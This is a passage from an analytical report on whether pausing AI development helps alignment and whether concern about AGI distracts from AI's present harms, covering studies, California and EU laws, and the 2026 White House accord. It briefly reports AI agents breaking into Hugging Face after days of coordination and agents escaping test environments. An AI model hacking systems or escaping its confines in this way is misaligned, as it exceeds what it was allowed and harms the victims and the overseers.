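A new method could also be safer, especially if regulators reward safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits on each company's risk would encourage companies to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. Without such limits, a company that chose a less efficient method would probably fall behind. The danger comes from waiting while companies compete only on capability, since waiting by itself does not favour safer or less safe methods.

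### When AGI looks far away

People may also work less on alignment if they think AGI is distant. In the earlier example, ten years of steady research lowered a 20% risk to 7.4%. If people did nothing until the last two years, the risk would fall only to about 16%. If they planned to start in the eighth year and AGI arrived in the seventh, it would still be 20%.

A loss of funding could make this worse. Forethought notes that much of the AI safety community's wealth comes from investments in AI companies, whose value could collapse during a slump in the industry. Donors would then have less to give at a time when the problem seemed less urgent. Some critics of a pause expect research to stagnate because researchers without new models to test might fall back on speculation. That seems unlikely in the first year or two, because they could still study unexplained failures of existing models.

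Forethought expects effort on alignment to grow during a long wait, as governments and charities come to recognise the danger. This is plausible if AI keeps improving visibly. Complacency is more likely if progress stalls, because the delay looks like proof that the worry was exaggerated. People who pause AI development out of fear have a reason to keep working on alignment, although their fear may fade if nothing happens for several years.

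### When these effects outweigh the research

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the overhang from a one-year pause would have to raise the danger at the highest level of capability by more than half to cancel the benefit of the five extra months of research. If research were only a quarter as productive, an increase of about 12% would be enough. An overhang is therefore most likely to make a pause harmful when safety research is unproductive and danger rises steeply with speed.

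Losing the lead matters most when a pause lasts longer than the leader's advantage, or when the rival's systems stay dangerous after the leader has completed its takeoff. Gan finds that a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to complete its takeoff can end the danger from both. If it can't, the chance is 79%, because the follower still completes its own, less safe takeoff.

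If a delay brings in more competitors, it also has to produce more safety research to keep the risk from rising. In Gan's racing scenario, a third company raises the cumulative hazard by about 84%, which would take about seven months of ordinary safety research to offset. The time needed is probably longer, because companies in the model race faster when research makes racing safer.

The effect of a change of method depends on how much more dangerous the new method is and how much earlier research still applies to it. If the new method started with a 30% risk instead of 20%, researchers who cut the remaining risk by about 10% a year would need four years to get back to 20%, assuming everything they learned before the change still applied. If only half of it did, they would need eight.

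Complacency cannot make AGI more dangerous by itself, but it can reduce research so much that other dangers outweigh the benefit of waiting. If AGI carries a 20% risk and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year, research has to lower the AGI risk only to 19.92% to justify waiting another year. If other dangers carry a 2% risk each year, research has to lower the AGI risk to 18.4%, and even a modest loss of interest could make waiting harmful.

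## Whether concern about AGI displaces work on present harms

People who think AGI is far away may neglect alignment research. Critics of the AI safety movement worry instead that talk of AGI draws attention, money and legislation away from the harm AI already does. Some people in the movement reply that focusing on present harm would leave the world unprepared for something much worse.

### The two accusations

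The argument became heated in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. The four objected in a statement that Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), published on 31 March.

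They complained that the letter did nothing about the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media or the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

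They argued that describing a chatbot as a powerful mind could divert attention and also lead people to blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it. The point about blame has held up better than their dismissal of "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned and coordinated for days, but OpenAI had chosen to run them without many of its usual safeguards.

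Others soon made similar complaints. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science". That June, a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. A House of Lords committee later said that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

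*Big bang, low bar*, a peer-reviewed reply to the *Nature* editorial, defends the opposite view. As its title suggests, the paper argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to justify preparing for it. For example, a family insures its house against fire even though a leaking pipe is much more likely.

This argument depends heavily on the probability of extinction. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, far more than any harm AI has done so far. A one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight deaths. Even a large expected loss does not determine how to spend the next million dollars, because that depends on what the money would achieve. A critic can accept that extinction would be worse than a benefits scandal and still think that auditors know how to prevent the scandal, while nobody knows how to prevent extinction.

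### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about a future AI catastrophe makes people worry less about AI's present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

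Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not explain the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

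Reading headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

The second experiment produced the best evidence for distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the study's many hypotheses. But in the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The p-value implies, with 95% confidence, that any fall was no larger than about 0.2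 points.

In the third experiment, people in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe. This is evidence against the worry that a few alarming headlines will make the public forget about bias and job losses.

However, reading five headlines differs from following the news for years, and participants could express concern about two dangers without choosing between them. Governments have to divide limited budgets. Officials also respond to lobbyists, party leaders and scandals, so budgets and laws can change even when public opinion does not. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as claiming only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present problems.

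### Budgets and laws

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

Showing that talk of AGI has displaced work on present harms requires evidence that this work suffered and that the talk was the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies this kind of test to several versions of the charge. For example, critics say that talk of extremely powerful AI attracts investment and hype. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased interest in investing in AI, and the investment then made others more worried about where it would lead. It takes the charge more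 seriously when it concerns technology executives, because those who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms.

The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI delayed protection against present harms. But EU officials justified the postponement by citing unfinished standards and the burden on companies, so this is poor evidence that fear of AGI caused the delay.

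Alignment funding can also support work on present harms. The audit of Twitter's feed by Milli and colleagues, one of the better studies of harm from a narrow system, received money from an alignment research centre. But one grant doesn't show how budgets change in general. A proper test would compare what governments and foundations spent on each kind of work before and after 2023. It would also compare that spending with what they would have spent without concern about AGI, which is much harder to estimate.

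Experts do not divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked them to choose, from 24 areas, the three that worried them most for 2025–2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). These shares are above the 12.5% expected from random choice but far from a consensus.

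Campaigners who fear extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They report that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, attention to present harms might help build support for laws against future ones. However, a voter who wants her job protected may not care about the security of AI test environments.

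### Near-term and long-term concerns

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that it is a mistake to divide people concerned with present harms from those concerned with future AI. They say people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and research, because these could affect how later systems turn out. For example, a regulator that can already inspect a bank's credit model will find it easier to inspect an AGI developer than a regulator starting from nothing. People working on privacy or bias could in turn use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

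Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think the labels themselves cause some of the trouble. They break the distinction into four questions, each with a range of possible answers:

- Capability: does the problem involve today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impact: will people feel the effects soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do researchers understand the problem?
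- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

The table applies these questions to four of the dangers that people associate with AI.

| Problem | AI it requires | When people feel the effects | Certainty | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased scoring of benefit claims | Existing | Now and for years afterwards | High | Thousands of families |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Existing | Now | High, though the causes are only partly clear | Small so far |
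| Gradual disempowerment | Existing at first, much stronger later | Over decades | Low | All of humanity |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Much more advanced | Unknown | Low | All of humanity |

The usual labels fit benefit scoring and a takeover well, but they fit a break-in by an agent and gradual disempowerment badly. The break-in is a present harm and a warning of a future one, while gradual disempowerment could begin with ordinary products. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases. They also mention that today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations, which would require no advance in AI.

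Their account also explains why opponents often talk past each other. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, and concluded that it was not a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now, which a forecast alone could not have resolved.

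Some disagreements are moral. Someone who thinks we owe the most to the worst-off people alive today may choose to work on discrimination even if she expects AGI in five years. Answering the four questions would not change her mind, but it would show her opponents that she understands their forecasts.

People can sometimes agree on a policy without settling such questions. *Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from law in which people support the same rule for different reasons. A trade union might want outside audits because software treats job applicants unfairly, and an alignment researcher might want them because agents escape from their test environments.

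### Measures that serve both, and measures that serve one

Outside audits, incident reporting and liability are the most promising measures for addressing both present harms and alignment risk. An auditor with a legal right to see a company's records could look for discrimination or for AI agents that exceed their instructions. But the two jobs need different skills. An audit office with ten staff would still have to decide how many to assign to each, so a shared law does not remove the competition for resources.

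Incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

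The Act therefore mainly serves people worried about catastrophe. A system that wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud would not meet its threshold. The Hugging Face attack might not have either, since the attack injured nobody and investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive OpenAI. A lower threshold would help people worried about present harms as well as those worried about catastrophe, because only the milder failures happen often enough to learn from.

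Another California law that took effect on the same day covers companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Their operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users they are talking to software if they might otherwise think it was a person. Users injured by a violation can sue. The law addresses a present harm and would do very little to control an AGI. California's legislature passed both laws in the same session, so at least in that case, concern about catastrophe did not prevent a law against an immediate harm.

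Liability can serve both aims because a company that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, whatever kind of AI caused it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products first sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. People can claim compensation for injury from a defective AI product without proving that the maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not, and the directive does not cover discrimination.

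### How the apparent distance of AGI affected American policy

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a larger advance. Two days later, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). He argued that five American companies were competing closely, that no single system was pulling ahead, and that models still could not set their own objectives, though he added that this could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, saying the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

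One disappointing product could not prove that. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors and that its performance on METR's tests fitted the existing trend exactly. It warned that policymakers would see preparation as less urgent and that officials such as Sacks might have a false sense of security.

But the administration's policy predated the remarks. The White House published its AI Action Plan, which favoured fewer restrictions, on 23 July, before GPT-5 came out. The apparent distance of AGI gave officials another argument for a policy they had already chosen.

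A year later, the administration was asking for more safeguards. In early August 2026, it met the leading AI companies to discuss rules for their most advanced models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord does not specify how auditors should test a model, and no government body appoints them. The accord also states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's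 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Policy probably changed partly because AGI suddenly looked closer, since Astra had appeared a few weeks before. But Sacks had also left his post by June, and the government had a concrete reason to act after the July break-ins. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a response to what agents had already done. The change was also limited. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

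Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so agencies could call even a simple machine-learning program that ranks benefit claims "super intelligence". The order imposes no duties on companies. The law firm thinks its instruction that officials propose a new legal definition within 60 days could matter later, though only Congress could adopt one. The firm also notes that voluntary commitments like the accord can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

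CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by that date.

The accord covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking, but not discrimination, surveillance or job losses. The administration already favoured light regulation, however, so it would probably not have passed strict laws on those subjects even if nobody had mentioned AGI. A year of talk about superintelligence did not make voters forget them either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the midterm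 elections. Many candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance, and state governments may act on those promises before Congress does.
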